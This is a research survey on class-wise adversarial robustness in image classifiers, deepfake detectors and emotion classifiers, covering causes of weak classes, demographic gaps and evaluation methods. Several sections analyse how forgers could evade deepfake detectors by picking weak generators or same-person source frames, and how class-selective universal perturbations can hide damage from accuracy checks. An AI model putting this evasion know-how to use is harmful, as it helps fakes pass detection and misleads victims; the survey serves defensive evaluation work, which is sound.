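Most experiments on class differences use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided equally among ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. Cats are usually the weakest class. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of adversarially trained classifier against five attacks. In all 20 combinations, cats had the lowest robust accuracy and cars the highest. With standard adversarial training, the gap between them was 46 percentage points under PGD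 but only 19 under a transfer attack, so a weak attack can make the classes look much more alike than they are.

The consistent order suggests that the cause lies in the data. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, reached the same conclusion after finding that changes to the architecture, optimiser and learning schedule had little effect on which classes did badly. They attribute the differences to similarity between classes. Classifiers mistake cats for dogs about as often as the reverse. In CIFAR-100, with its hundred finer classes, they often mistake one kind of person for another but almost never for a reptile. Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, had already proposed that attacks move items to the nearest class, and used distances between classes to predict which labels an attack would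 produce most often.

The best evidence that a class's robustness depends on the other classes comes from *DAFA*, in which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one robust classifier on cats and four other animals, and another on cats and four classes of vehicle. Cats were the weakest class in the first and the strongest in the second.

Lee and colleagues also found that, across all ten classes, a class's average distance from the others correlates with its robust accuracy. This is weaker evidence because they measured the distances inside the robust classifier. A classifier that often misclassifies cats will probably also place them close to other animals, whatever the cause of its errors.

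Under PGD, Tian and colleagues' standard classifier identified 25% of cats and 39% of dogs correctly. Similarity between two classes can't explain such a gap, since it is the same in both directions. The number of close neighbours each class has may explain some of it. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), cats lie close to birds and deer as well as dogs.

### What adversarial training does to the gap

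*GF-Score* (2026), a method for evaluating robustness class by class, credits Benz and colleagues with first documenting that adversarial training widens the gap between classes. Their worst class was about 9 percentage points below the average clean accuracy of 92.9% after ordinary training, and about 30 points below an average of 78.9% after adversarial training.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. The table shows their error rates, with a PGD budget of 8/255 for the attacked images:

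| Images | Training | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Clean | Adversarial | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Attacked | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked | Adversarial | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Adversarial training makes every class more robust, but it helps cats least. After ordinary training, there was no gap between classes under attack only because the classifier failed completely on all of them.

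Adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy in percentage points, but the ratio of error rates between classes stayed about the same. The difference between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points, while cats had about six times as many errors as cars both before and after. In Benz and colleagues' results, too, the worst class had a little over twice the average error rate under both standard and adversarial training. Adversarial training roughly tripled the errors overall, and the gap in percentage points grew with them.

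Xu and colleagues asked whether a larger gap between classes is simply to be expected from a less accurate classifier. They answered with a simplified case in which adversarial training shifts errors from one class to the other.

If two equally common classes have normally distributed scores, and the broad class has $K$ times the standard deviation of the tight one, ordinary training puts the boundary where the two density curves cross, because moving it either way would lose more items of one class than it gained of the other. A larger share of the broad class falls on the wrong side. Adversarial training minimises the errors that remain after an attack, and the worst attack moves every item towards the other class by the full budget $\varepsilon$, so it is equivalent to ordinary training on two classes whose centres have each moved inwards by $\varepsilon$. As the centres approach each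 other, the tight class's density at the old boundary rises faster than the broad class's, so the crossing point moves towards the broad class. This raises the broad class's error on unattacked items and lowers the tight class's.

In the earlier example, A is the broad class. The threshold with the fewest clean errors is −0.11. An attack of 0.8 roughly triples the density of class A at that point and multiplies the density of class B by almost ten, which moves the best threshold to −0.49. The table gives the accuracy at each threshold:

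| Threshold | What it achieves | A, clean | B, clean | A, attacked | B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal clean accuracy | 97.7% | 97.7% | 88.5% | 65.5% |
| −0.11 | Fewest clean errors | 97.0% | 98.7% | 86.2% | 73.4% |
| −0.27 | Equal robust accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| −0.49 | Fewest errors under attack | 93.5% | 99.9% | 76.2% | 91.6% |

Class B is more vulnerable to attack than class A after ordinary training but less vulnerable after adversarial training, so the data alone don't determine which class fails first.

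The argument is sound, but it doesn't fit CIFAR-10 very well. If it did, adversarial training should lower the clean error of the easy classes, yet the error on cars rose from 1.8% to 6.1%. Lee and colleagues also found no correlation between a class's spread and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. So unequal spread can produce a gap, but it probably isn't the main reason cats do so badly.

### Too few training examples

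In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) separate two effects of making a classifier robust. The classifier has to ignore cues that an attacker can reverse, which lowers accuracy on all classes. With less evidence left, it also relies more on how common each class is, which lowers accuracy on the rare ones.

Their numerical example has 52 cues and one class that is about 7.4 times as common as the other. Four cues are strong, averaging +1 for the rare class and −1 for the common one. The other 48 are weak, averaging +0.5 and −0.5. Every cue has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can change each by 0.75, which is enough to reverse the sign of a weak cue's average but not a strong one's.

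The ordinary classifier uses all 52 cues, which puts each class's centre 4 standard deviations from the midpoint between them. The robust classifier uses only the four strong ones, which leaves 2. The imbalance then pushes the boundary towards the rare class by

$$\frac{\ln R}{2s}$$

where $R$ is the ratio of the class sizes and $s$ is the distance from the midpoint to each centre, after the attack in the case of the robust classifier. Here $\ln R$ is 2. For the ordinary classifier $s$ is 4, so the boundary moves by only 0.25. The attack leaves the robust classifier with an $s$ of 0.5, so the boundary moves by 2, right to the centre of the rare class. The robust classifier therefore gets half of the rare class wrong even without an attack, while its error on the common class stays below 0.1%. With equal class sizes, both error rates would be 2.3%.

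The damage from imbalance depends on the shape of the distributions. Hu and colleagues show that the effect is different when extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution.

*Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested class imbalance on real images by training classifiers on 5,000 images from each of five CIFAR-10 classes and 50 from each of the other five. Clean accuracy on the common classes was about twice that on the rare classes after ordinary training, and about 16 times that on the rare classes after adversarial training. The adversarially trained classifier had 0% accuracy on three of the five rare classes, with or without an attack.

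Trucks were one of those three. With balanced training data, Tian and colleagues' standard classifier correctly identified 67% of attacked trucks, one of its best results. A class that looks like few others can still fail if the training set has too few examples of it.

### Relying on one fragile cue

A classifier may recognise a class by a detail that a small perturbation removes. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) reports that networks pick out whichever frequencies best separate each class, and that larger networks and more varied training images don't fully prevent this. Tian and colleagues found that changing image backgrounds could make the weakest class more robust, so their classifier had probably been using the background as a cue.

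Benz and colleagues tested whether fragile features explain the differences between classes. They trained one classifier on a version of CIFAR-10 in which mainly fragile features were useful, and another on a version in which mainly robust features were. Accuracy differed between classes for both classifiers, so they conclude that the fragility of the features contributes little to the differences. But they compared accuracy on unaltered images, which doesn't show how well the classifiers would recognize each class under attack.

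This problem is more likely in deepfake detectors. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* attributes their vulnerability to a reliance on subtle artefacts that perturbations easily disrupt. According to *SimLBR* (Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues, 2026), many detectors learn a tight boundary around the fakes in their training data and treat everything else as real by default. One detector described in *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) labelled 949 of 1,000 fakes as real while still classifying most authentic images correctly.

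A class looks robust if the classifier falls back on its label for damaged images. When Benz and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on one class was strikingly high because the classifier was also giving that label to many images from other classes. Similarly, a detector that calls every damaged image real will seem robust on real images, even though it no longer distinguishes them from fakes.

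A detector can also default to "fake". On unfamiliar recordings, Zhou and Wang's speech detector labelled most items synthetic, including genuine ones. Researchers disagree about which default is better. Dhakal and colleagues want a tight boundary around real images, with "fake" as the default. *Stay-Positive* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite, that a detector should look only for traces of a generator and call an image real if it finds none. The two proposals would probably expose different classes to attack. An attacker could discredit a genuine photograph under the first by making it look unusual in any way, and could pass off a fake under the second by erasing the generator's traces.

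Training on varied images can also change which classes are weakest. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) cites evidence that random cropping raises average accuracy but can significantly lower it for certain classes. Developers often train deepfake detectors on compressed or blurred copies of images, so they would need to check the effect on real and fake images separately.

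### When equal accuracy costs robustness

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that trying to fix these differences by requiring a classifier to be equally accurate on every group can make it less robust overall.

Tran and colleagues' theory also uses a broad class and a tight one. The broad class has more clean errors, so equalising the errors means moving the boundary towards the tight class. Adversarial training moves it the other way. They prove that, of all boundaries between the two centres, the one that gives both classes equal clean accuracy has the smallest average distance to the items.

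In the example, that boundary is the threshold of 0, where the average robust accuracy of the two classes is 77%, compared with 84% at −0.49. Accuracy is lower at 0 because that threshold puts the dense cluster of class B within the attacker's reach. The average distance to the boundary barely reflects this loss, since it is 1.51 at 0 and 1.53 at −0.49. The loss depends on the share of items that lie within the attacker's budget, which Nanda and colleagues' curves show.

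Tran and colleagues then trained deep networks on UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images, with a penalty for unequal losses between groups. As the penalty increased, the groups' accuracies became more equal, but clean errors increased and the average distance to the decision boundary fell. They estimated that distance by the gap between the two highest output probabilities, which measures confidence. Their attacks give more direct evidence. The share of images classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it was up to 9% larger with the penalty. That share excludes images the network misclassified before the attack, so the additional clean errors can't explain the increase.

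The conflict is between robustness and equal *clean* accuracy. In the example, equalising robust accuracy at −0.27 gives an average robust accuracy of 82.5%, less than two points below the best possible. Some training methods try to equalise robust accuracy by targeting the class where it is lowest.

### What carries over to detectors and emotion classifiers

Nearly all of these experiments used general image collections, but boundary distance also applies directly to a deepfake detector, which has one score and one threshold. Carlini and Farid in effect measured this distance roughly when they found that real images needed larger changes than fakes to be misclassified.

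When the only labels are real and fake, similarity alone can't make one class weaker than the other, because each is the other's only neighbour. But it can magnify a difference that has another cause. Lee and colleagues prove that when one of two classes is broader, the gap between their errors grows as the classes get closer. More realistic fakes might therefore widen the gap between misses and false alarms, but none of these studies tested that on a detector. Similarity could also explain why attacks succeed more easily on some generators' fakes, such as the NeuralTextures videos in Hussain and colleagues' tests.

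Either real or fake items could have the more widely spread scores. A detector trained on one generator may give that generator's fakes very similar scores and spread out the scores of real images, but the pattern may change with fakes from other sources. The detector's scores on clean items would show which class is more spread out. The example also assumes that an attack moves both classes' scores equally far. That assumption may be wrong for detectors built on encoders like those in RA-Det, because Wang and colleagues found that those encoders' features are less stable for generated images than for real ones.

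It is also unclear which class adversarial training favours in a detector. When Uddin, Farooq and Malik retrained audio detectors on attacked recordings, they reported the AUC, which can't show whether accuracy improved more on genuine or synthetic speech.

Emotion labels are more like CIFAR-10, with several classes, some of them similar to each other. The experiment with cats suggests that fear should be less robust when surprise is also a possible label. Wang, Li and colleagues' results for rare classes suggest that adversarial training could improve average robustness while leaving almost no correct answers for an emotion that is rare in the training data, as disgust often is. One way to look for such an effect would be to break down the robust accuracy of Mousavi and colleagues' defended speech classifiers by emotion.

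Emotion data has two features that these experiments lack. First, people disagree about some labels. An ambiguous face belongs near the decision boundary, and training that pushes it away makes the classifier more certain than people are. Second, systems that predict valence and arousal have no decision boundary, so comparing emotions requires measuring how far the same perturbation moves the prediction for each one.

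## What does an attacker gain by choosing a weak category?

An average error rate measures how often an attacker succeeds when picking categories at random. Suppose a detector misses 2%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 30% of the fakes from five generators. On a test set with equal numbers of fakes from each, it misses 10%. An attacker who knows that the detector is weakest on the fifth generator will use only that one, and 30% of the fakes will get through.

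If $m_i$ is the miss rate for category $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of fakes that the attacker makes in that category, the overall share that gets through is

$$\sum_i q_i m_i\le\max_i m_i$$

The published average is the same sum, but it uses each generator's share of the test set instead of its share of the attacker's fakes. If only 2% of the test fakes came from the fifth generator and the rest were divided equally among the others, the average would be 5.5%, but the attacker could still get 30% of their fakes through by using only that generator.

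Knowing the weak category helps an attacker more when they can try several times. If each fake passes or fails independently, an attacker who picks a generator at random for each of five attempts gets at least one fake through 41% of the time. One who uses the fifth generator every time does so 83% of the time. But an attacker who wrongly believes that the 8% generator is the weakest does slightly worse than one who chooses at random.

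### What is open to choice?

The gain depends on what the fake is for. Someone who needs a face for an invented profile can choose the generator, the person and the expression. Someone impersonating a particular politician has to match that politician's sex, age and skin tone. A fake ransom call has to sound frightened, even if the detector handles another emotion worse. The attacker can usually still choose the generator, so choosing a weak generator category is useful in the widest range of attacks.

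The choice of category can also make a large difference. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Talking-Bench*, studied videos in which a program animates a photograph of a face to match a soundtrack. They trained detectors on fakes from seven generators and tested them on fakes from an eighth, leaving out each generator in turn. At a threshold meant to flag only 0.1% of real videos, a CLIP-based detector called Adapter caught more than 85% of the fakes from every left-out generator except Float. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, left Face2Face out of the training data because pilot runs had shown that it was the hardest technique to detect without training on it. An attacker would choose a technique for the same reason. Their Xception detector had an AUC of only 0.58 on Face2Face fakes.

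An attacker targeting an emotion classifier may be able to choose which wrong label to aim for. For example, a caller who wants an angry recording to pass as anything calmer only has to push it across the nearest decision boundary that leads to a calmer label. An attacker who needs one particular label has to reach that label even if another is closer.

To use any of these choices, the attacker has to know which category is weakest for the detector and threshold in use. Published benchmarks, a substitute detector or trial submissions can provide hints, but rankings often change between detectors. When Hussain and colleagues attacked two detectors with queries, NeuralTextures videos were the easiest to pass off as real to one, and Deepfakes videos to the other. AffectDF's equal error rates by emotion and generator are no better as a guide, since each is measured at its own threshold.

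### Does the person shown make a difference?

Trinh and Liu (2021), in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, tested three detectors on face collections balanced by race and gender, and found that error rates differed between groups by up to 10.7 percentage points. According to Brown and Russell's summary, one detector wrongly flagged 14.0% of real women as fake but only 7.7% of real men. The detection rate for fakes of African people, especially men, was 4.7 to 10.7 points lower than for others. Of these two differences, only the lower detection rate would help someone trying to get a fake accepted.

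Trinh and Liu trace part of the problem to the fakes used to train detectors. Swapping a face onto someone of a different race or gender tends to produce a face that looks irregular, so detectors can learn to associate certain faces with forgery. The training data also affected which groups were disadvantaged. For example, detectors trained on a collection of blended images discriminated mainly against Asian women.

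Wu and colleagues designed their benchmark to compare groups. It has 2,964 real videos and 23,712 fakes, balanced across 48 groups defined by two genders, four races and six age ranges. For one detector, FTCN, they measured how many fakes it caught in each group at a shared threshold. The table converts their results into miss rates:

| People shown | Fakes missed, 0.1% false alarms | Fakes missed, 1% false alarms |
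|---|---|---|
| Women | 68.8% | 10.7% |
| Men | 57.2% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 66.2% | 11.3% |
| Black | 54.9% | 8.5% |
| Indian | 63.3% | 9.6% |
| White | 67.5% | 13.2% |

At the stricter threshold, an attacker who showed only women would have got 69% of the fakes through, compared with an average of 63%. At the looser one, choosing women would have gained nothing. The gap at the stricter threshold is 11.7 points, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 19.7. That threshold is rather fragile, however, because 0.1% of the 291 real test videos is less than one video, so the highest-scoring real video effectively set it.

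The intervals for the four races overlap, so the order in the table may be partly due to chance. That order conflicts with the usual assumption that fakes of Black people are the hardest to catch. Age is even harder for an attacker to use, because the differences between age groups varied from one generator to another. Wu and colleagues found no such variation for gender or race.

The other new studies also compare groups, but many of their summary figures don't separate misses from false alarms.

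### Misses or false alarms?

A common measure, the maximum equalized odds gap, takes the larger of two differences:

$$\max\left(\max_g c_g-\min_g c_g,\ \max_g a_g-\min_g a_g\right)$$

Here $c_g$ is the share of fakes caught in group $g$, and $a_g$ is the share of real items accepted. A gap of 20 points could mean that fakes in one group evade detection much more often, or that the detector wrongly flags real items in one group much more often.

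For four detectors trained on balanced data, Wu and colleagues report gaps of 5.6 to 31.0 points across eight groups defined by gender and race. The study's other figures imply that these are gaps in false alarm rates. Xception, for example, has a gap of 22.2 points but an accuracy of 99.35%, which means about 17 errors on 2,611 test videos. A 22-point gap in the share of fakes caught would require about 64 misses in one group alone. The same calculation rules out misses as the source of the other three detectors' gaps. At the threshold used for these figures, the reported gaps would therefore not help someone trying to evade detection.

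When Wu and colleagues divided the test set into all 48 groups, the gap reached 100 points for two of the detectors. Each group had only about six real videos, so a few mistakes can produce a gap that large.

Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, used a much larger test set of 329,309 face images and six groups, defined by gender and three ranges of skin tone. EfficientNet-B4, a standard image classifier trained as a detector, falsely flagged up to 33.0% of the real faces in the worst group, which was dark-skinned, and 24.1 points fewer in the best. (The study's main table gives the maximum equalized odds gap as 17.6 points, which is inconsistent, since it can't be smaller than the gap in false alarms.)

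Their own detector, trained to make its errors similar across groups, falsely flagged at most 3.4% of real faces and missed fewer than 3% of fakes in every group. The largest gap between groups in either kind of error was 1.5 percentage points, so an attacker would gain almost nothing on this test set by choosing whom to show in a fake. When four of the dataset's collections were tested separately, the gap ranged from 5.6 to 24.1 points. An attacker who could choose both the person and the type of fake might therefore gain more, if those gaps are in missed fakes.

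Brown and Russell provide the clearest evidence that misses can differ too. They divided faces into 14 groups, using software to estimate gender and one of seven ethnicities. On OpenForensics, a collection of photographs that often show several people, the two kinds of error had very different gaps:

| Detector | Gap in fakes caught | Gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 15.8 points | 5.7 points |
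| Xception | 15.4 points | 5.3 points |

These are differences between the best and worst groups, so the attacker's gain over the average would be smaller. The gap would also be easy to overlook, since Xception's accuracy was only two points lower on its worst group (92.9%) than overall (94.9%).

Other results don't show which error is responsible for a difference between groups. *BabelFake* (2026), a multilingual collection of fake videos, compares groups by AUC. Most differences by sex or ethnicity are below 4 points on a scale of 100. The largest is 6.4 points, for a detector with an AUC of 81.1 on white people and 74.7 on everyone else.

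### The group most often accused may be the worst one to choose

A group with more false alarms can also have fewer misses. If a detector rates every real and fake face in one group as more likely to be fake, it will falsely flag more of that group's real faces but also catch more of its fakes. A forger would then do better to avoid the group with the most false alarms.

Some evidence suggests that detectors behave this way. Ezeakunne and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of an image affected EfficientNet-B4's output. On real faces, it responded to broad areas of skin, and they argue that it had learned to treat skin texture as a sign of forgery. That would also raise the scores of fake faces with the same texture. But the maps show only one image per group, and the highlighted areas looked similar in all six groups, so the maps alone don't explain why dark-skinned people fared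 worse.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *FairReL* that an Xception detector flagged real Black women as fake more than three times as often as real white men. If this happened because the detector gives higher fake scores to both real and fake images of Black women, fakes of white men would be easier to pass off. If the detector is instead worse at separating real from fake images of Black women, fakes of Black women could be easier to pass off. Comparing the two groups' miss rates at the same threshold would distinguish these explanations.

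Much recent work on fairness focuses on false alarms. The training method in *FYC* (2026), for instance, penalises differences between groups on real images only. This makes sense for protecting people from false accusations, but it doesn't directly prevent a forger from exploiting differences in how often the detector misses fakes. High false alarm rates do help someone who wants to discredit real footage.

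The differences above also come from tests on fakes that nobody had perturbed to fool the detector. A detector that misses such fakes at the same rate in every category may still have unequal miss rates under attack. Tran and colleagues found that forcing a classifier to be equally accurate on every group can make it easier to attack.

### Starting from a frame of the real person

In *Fair Talking-Bench*, the choice of source photograph mattered far more than the person's race or gender. The standard test uses real videos from three collections and fakes made from photographs of other people. Wu and colleagues also made fakes of the people in the real videos, with the same soundtracks. This is close to what an impersonator would do with a video of the intended victim.

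In a controlled comparison, the real videos, soundtracks and generators stayed the same and only the source images changed. The next table shows the share of fakes caught at the 0.1% false alarm threshold:

| Detector | Fakes of other people | Fakes of the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 92.2% | 1.9% |
| FTCN | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| TALL | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adapter | 88.8% | 0.3% |

The AUC fell to between 0.42 and 0.55, or roughly chance. It was between 0.38 and 0.50 in a separate test with newly recorded videos of 126 people. Wu and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned to separate the people in the real videos from the people in the fakes. The detectors may instead have learned to distinguish the photograph collection from ordinary video frames. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the people and the source of the images changed together.

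An impersonator would benefit either way, without having to compute a perturbation. The result also casts doubt on the demographic differences measured in the standard test. If the detectors were mainly recognising where the faces came from, those differences may not apply to fakes made from a video of the victim.

### Perturbations that fool only chosen classes

Instead of looking for a weak class, an attacker can try to create one. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier on most images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, designed one that damages only the classes the attacker chooses. They add the same pattern $\delta$ to every image, but train it with a loss that has two parts:

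$$L=\alpha L_{chosen}+\beta L_{other}$$

For an image $x$ from a chosen class, the first part is a many-label version of the loss that Hussain and colleagues used against video detectors, with $Z_c$ as the logit of the original label:

$$L_{chosen}=\max\left(Z_c(x+\delta)-\max_{i\ne c}Z_i(x+\delta),\,0\right)$$

The second part applies to images from all the other classes. It is the cross-entropy between the classifier's answers before and after the change, so it penalises the pattern for changing them. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between doing damage and hiding it.

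Both parts are necessary. Zhang and colleagues tested this on five of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100. When they trained the pattern on those five alone, accuracy fell by 63 points on the chosen classes and 54 points on the rest. With both parts, it fell by 49 points on the chosen classes and 17 on the rest. They also drew half of each training batch from the chosen classes. Without this, the other 95 classes dominated the training, and the pattern barely reduced accuracy on any class.

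The attack was more selective on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 10/255, accuracy on five chosen classes fell from 90.9% to 9.4%, while accuracy on the other five fell from 92.4% to 82.2%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the budget was 15/255. In the strongest case, accuracy on three aircraft classes fell from 86.0% to 7.3%, while accuracy on the rest fell from 78.3% to 62.2%. In the weakest case, accuracy fell by 1.5 points more on the chosen classes than on the others.

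The patterns transferred unevenly between networks. A pattern computed on ResNet152 lowered VGG16's accuracy on aircraft by 55 points, but one computed on VGG16 lowered ResNet152's accuracy by less than one point.

### Could an accuracy check miss the damage?

If a class makes up a share $w$ of the items and the attack lowers its accuracy by $D$, while lowering accuracy on everything else by $d$, overall accuracy falls by

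$$wD+(1-w)d$$

Suppose 5% of the recordings sent to an emotion classifier are angry, and it classifies 80% of those correctly. An attack that made it misclassify every angry recording without affecting the others would lower overall accuracy by only four percentage points. An operator might attribute the drop to a temporary problem with the microphones.

The ImageNet attack was meant to damage only the three aircraft classes, but it also damaged the other 997. The aircraft classes are 0.3% of the total, so the damage to them would lower overall accuracy by about 0.2 points if all classes were equally common. The damage to the other classes lowers it by another 16 points. Any reasonable accuracy check would detect a drop that large, although it wouldn't show that aircraft were the target.

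A deepfake detector should be an easier target for this kind of attack. Pushing every score towards "real" lets fakes pass and keeps real images classified as real, so the two parts of the loss don't conflict. If the pattern made OmniAID label everything real, its accuracy with one fake per hundred images would rise from 94.8% to 99%, and the operator might mistake this for an improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested only classifiers of ordinary objects and scenes, so this prediction still needs testing.

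Selectivity matters mainly when the attacker can alter everything the classifier receives, for example by tampering with a camera or the software that prepares uploads. An attacker who alters only their own files has no reason to preserve the classifier's accuracy on other people's files.

### When does the attacker know the true class?

An attacker can do more damage by computing a separate pattern for each class. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, compared this with using a single pattern for all classes, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The single pattern lowered a standard classifier's overall accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%, but did not reduce its accuracy on birds. Separate patterns lowered accuracy on every class to around 10% or lower.

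Benz and colleagues say that class-wise patterns aren't a practical attack, because the attacker doesn't know the true class of an incoming image and so can't tell which pattern to add. They use the patterns only to train a more robust classifier. The objection doesn't apply to CD-UAP, which adds the same pattern to every image.

The objection also doesn't apply to most forgers, who know that their own files are fake and which generator they used. Galdi and colleagues relied on this when they trained a separate filter for each deepfake technique. Similarly, a person who records an angry message usually knows it is meant to sound angry. The objection is stronger for someone who intercepts other people's recordings and has to guess the emotion in each one before choosing a pattern. If a recording is ambiguous, even its speaker may not know which label annotators would give it.

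### Has anyone exploited these differences?

Several papers say that attackers could exploit demographic differences. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Fairness Generalization in Deepfake Detection*, write that higher accuracy on lighter-skinned faces allows attackers to target particular populations and evade detection. That doesn't follow from accuracy alone, since the difference could come entirely from real faces being flagged as fake, which wouldn't help an attacker evade detection. Brown and Russell make a similar claim, but cite a method for generating fair data, a deepfake dataset and a law review article, none of which tests such an attack. Wu and colleagues are more careful, and say only that adversaries could exploit the weaknesses they found. The weaknesses they name concern unfamiliar generators and fakes of the same people, not any demographic group.

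No published experiment appears to have had an attacker use one set of results to choose whom to depict and then get more fakes past the detector on new material. None of these claims comes with a documented case of a forger doing so either. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an operator who discovers a missed fake usually can't tell whether the forger chose the person to exploit a weak category.

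Researchers have tuned speech generators to evade detectors, both for ASVspoof 5 and in Cui and colleagues' experiment. This is more work than picking the generator a detector misses most often, which takes only a published table of miss rates or enough trial submissions. The cases above come from laboratories and a competition, so they don't show how often real forgers do either.

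## How should per-class vulnerability be measured and reported?

A single robust accuracy for a whole test set can hide a class that the model almost always misclassifies under attack. To find such a class, an evaluator has to measure every class under the same conditions, with an attack strong enough to reveal the weakness and enough items in each class to rule out chance.

### The order of an evaluation

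The evaluator should set the threshold before testing, using data separate from the test set, and keep it the same for every class and attack. Changing it after seeing the results can make fakes look more robust and real items less robust, or the reverse. Separate equal error rates for each emotion have the same problem, because each is calculated at its own threshold.

The next step is to write down what the attacker wants, knows and may change. A robustness claim can be invalid without a precise statement of this kind, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences. For a detector, the statement should name the direction of the attack, and for an emotion classifier, it should say whether the attack is targeted or untargeted.

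The evaluator then attacks each class at several budgets, since a large budget can hide differences between classes. The checklist recommends plotting the success rate against the budget until it reaches 100%, and checking that multi-step attacks succeed more often than single-step ones. The evaluator should run these checks on each class separately, because an attack can work on average and still fail on one class, as Galdi and colleagues' filters apparently did on Deepfakes videos.

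A defended classifier should also be tested with an attack designed for its defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate, and a class may look robust only because nobody has found the right attack on it.

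When an evaluator runs several attacks, an item should count as correct only if it survives all of them. For class $k$ with $n_k$ test items, the robust accuracy is then

$$A_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\ \min_{a}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i))=k\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the classifier still labels item $x_i$ correctly after attack $a$, and the attacks include leaving the item unchanged. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half of the fearful faces and another fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but 0% if an attacker can try both.

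Finally, studies should report the counts behind every rate. If a classifier recognises 30 of 50 fearful recordings before an attack and 5 after it, its robust accuracy on fear is 10%, and the attack success rate among the recordings it originally recognised is 25 out of 30, or 83%. Without the counts, readers can't calculate one figure from the other or tell when a rate is based on a single item, as UFD's was, or on none, as FIRE's was.

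### Summarising the differences

Suppose an emotion classifier's robust accuracy is 62% for happy, 50% for neutral, 44% for angry, 34% for surprise and 10% for fear. The mean is 40%. The worst-class robust accuracy is 10%, and the gap between the best and worst class is 52 percentage points.

The gap ignores the three emotions in the middle. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, takes all of them into account. For $K$ classes with a mean of $\bar{A}$, it is

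$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}|A_i-A_j|}{2K^2\bar{A}}$$

The five emotions form ten pairs, whose differences add up to 240 points. The double sum counts each pair twice, so

$$G=\frac{480}{2\times25\times40}=0.24$$

The coefficient is 0 when all classes are equally robust. Its maximum for $K$ classes is $(K-1)/K$, which is 0.8 for five emotions but 0.5 for a detector with two classes. With two classes, the coefficient adds no information beyond the two accuracies.

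The Gini coefficient measures relative differences. If a stronger attack halved all five accuracies, the gap would shrink to 26 points but the coefficient would stay at 0.24. The coefficient also depends on whether it is computed from accuracies or error rates. For the error rates, which have a mean of 60%, it is 0.16. A classifier with a robust accuracy of 10% on every emotion would be useless, yet its gap and Gini coefficient would both be zero, so both measures should be reported with the worst-class accuracy.

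None of these numbers shows what the weak class turns into. For that, the evaluator runs a targeted attack from each class towards every other and records the results in a matrix:

$$S_{ij}=\text{share of correctly classified items of class } i \text{ that the attack turns into } j$$

Five emotions require 20 such attacks, and seven require 42. Unlike the rows of a confusion matrix, these rows don't have to add up to 100%, because the same fearful recording may be easy to turn into either surprise or anger. The matrix also doesn't have to be symmetric. Attacks might turn fear into surprise 80% of the time and surprise into fear 38% of the time, which would suggest that similarity between the two emotions isn't the only reason the attacks succeed.

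The matrix also helps check the untargeted attack. An attacker who accepts any wrong label should succeed at least as often as one who needs a particular label. If the untargeted success rate for a class is lower than the highest entry in its row, the untargeted attack was too weak.

### How many items does a class need?

If the 10% for fear comes from 5 correct answers out of 50, it is only a rough estimate. The Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with an observed share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ items:

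$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96, which gives about 4% to 21%. With 50 correct out of 500, the interval would be 8% to 13%. The formula is especially useful for weak classes because it still works when accuracy is near zero. If the classifier had got all 50 wrong, the interval would run from 0% to 7%, whereas the simpler textbook formula would give an interval of zero width.

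The interval assumes that the items are independent. Fifty recordings by five actors provide less information than fifty recordings by fifty people, so the interval is too narrow for collections of acted speech.

Choosing the worst class after seeing the results also biases its measured accuracy, which on average falls below the true minimum. If the true robust accuracy were 40% for all five emotions and the evaluator tested 50 items of each, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 7 points. By chance alone, the lowest of the five would average about 32%, and the gap between best and worst would average about 16 points. The bias grows with the number of classes, because there are more chances for one of them to score unusually low.

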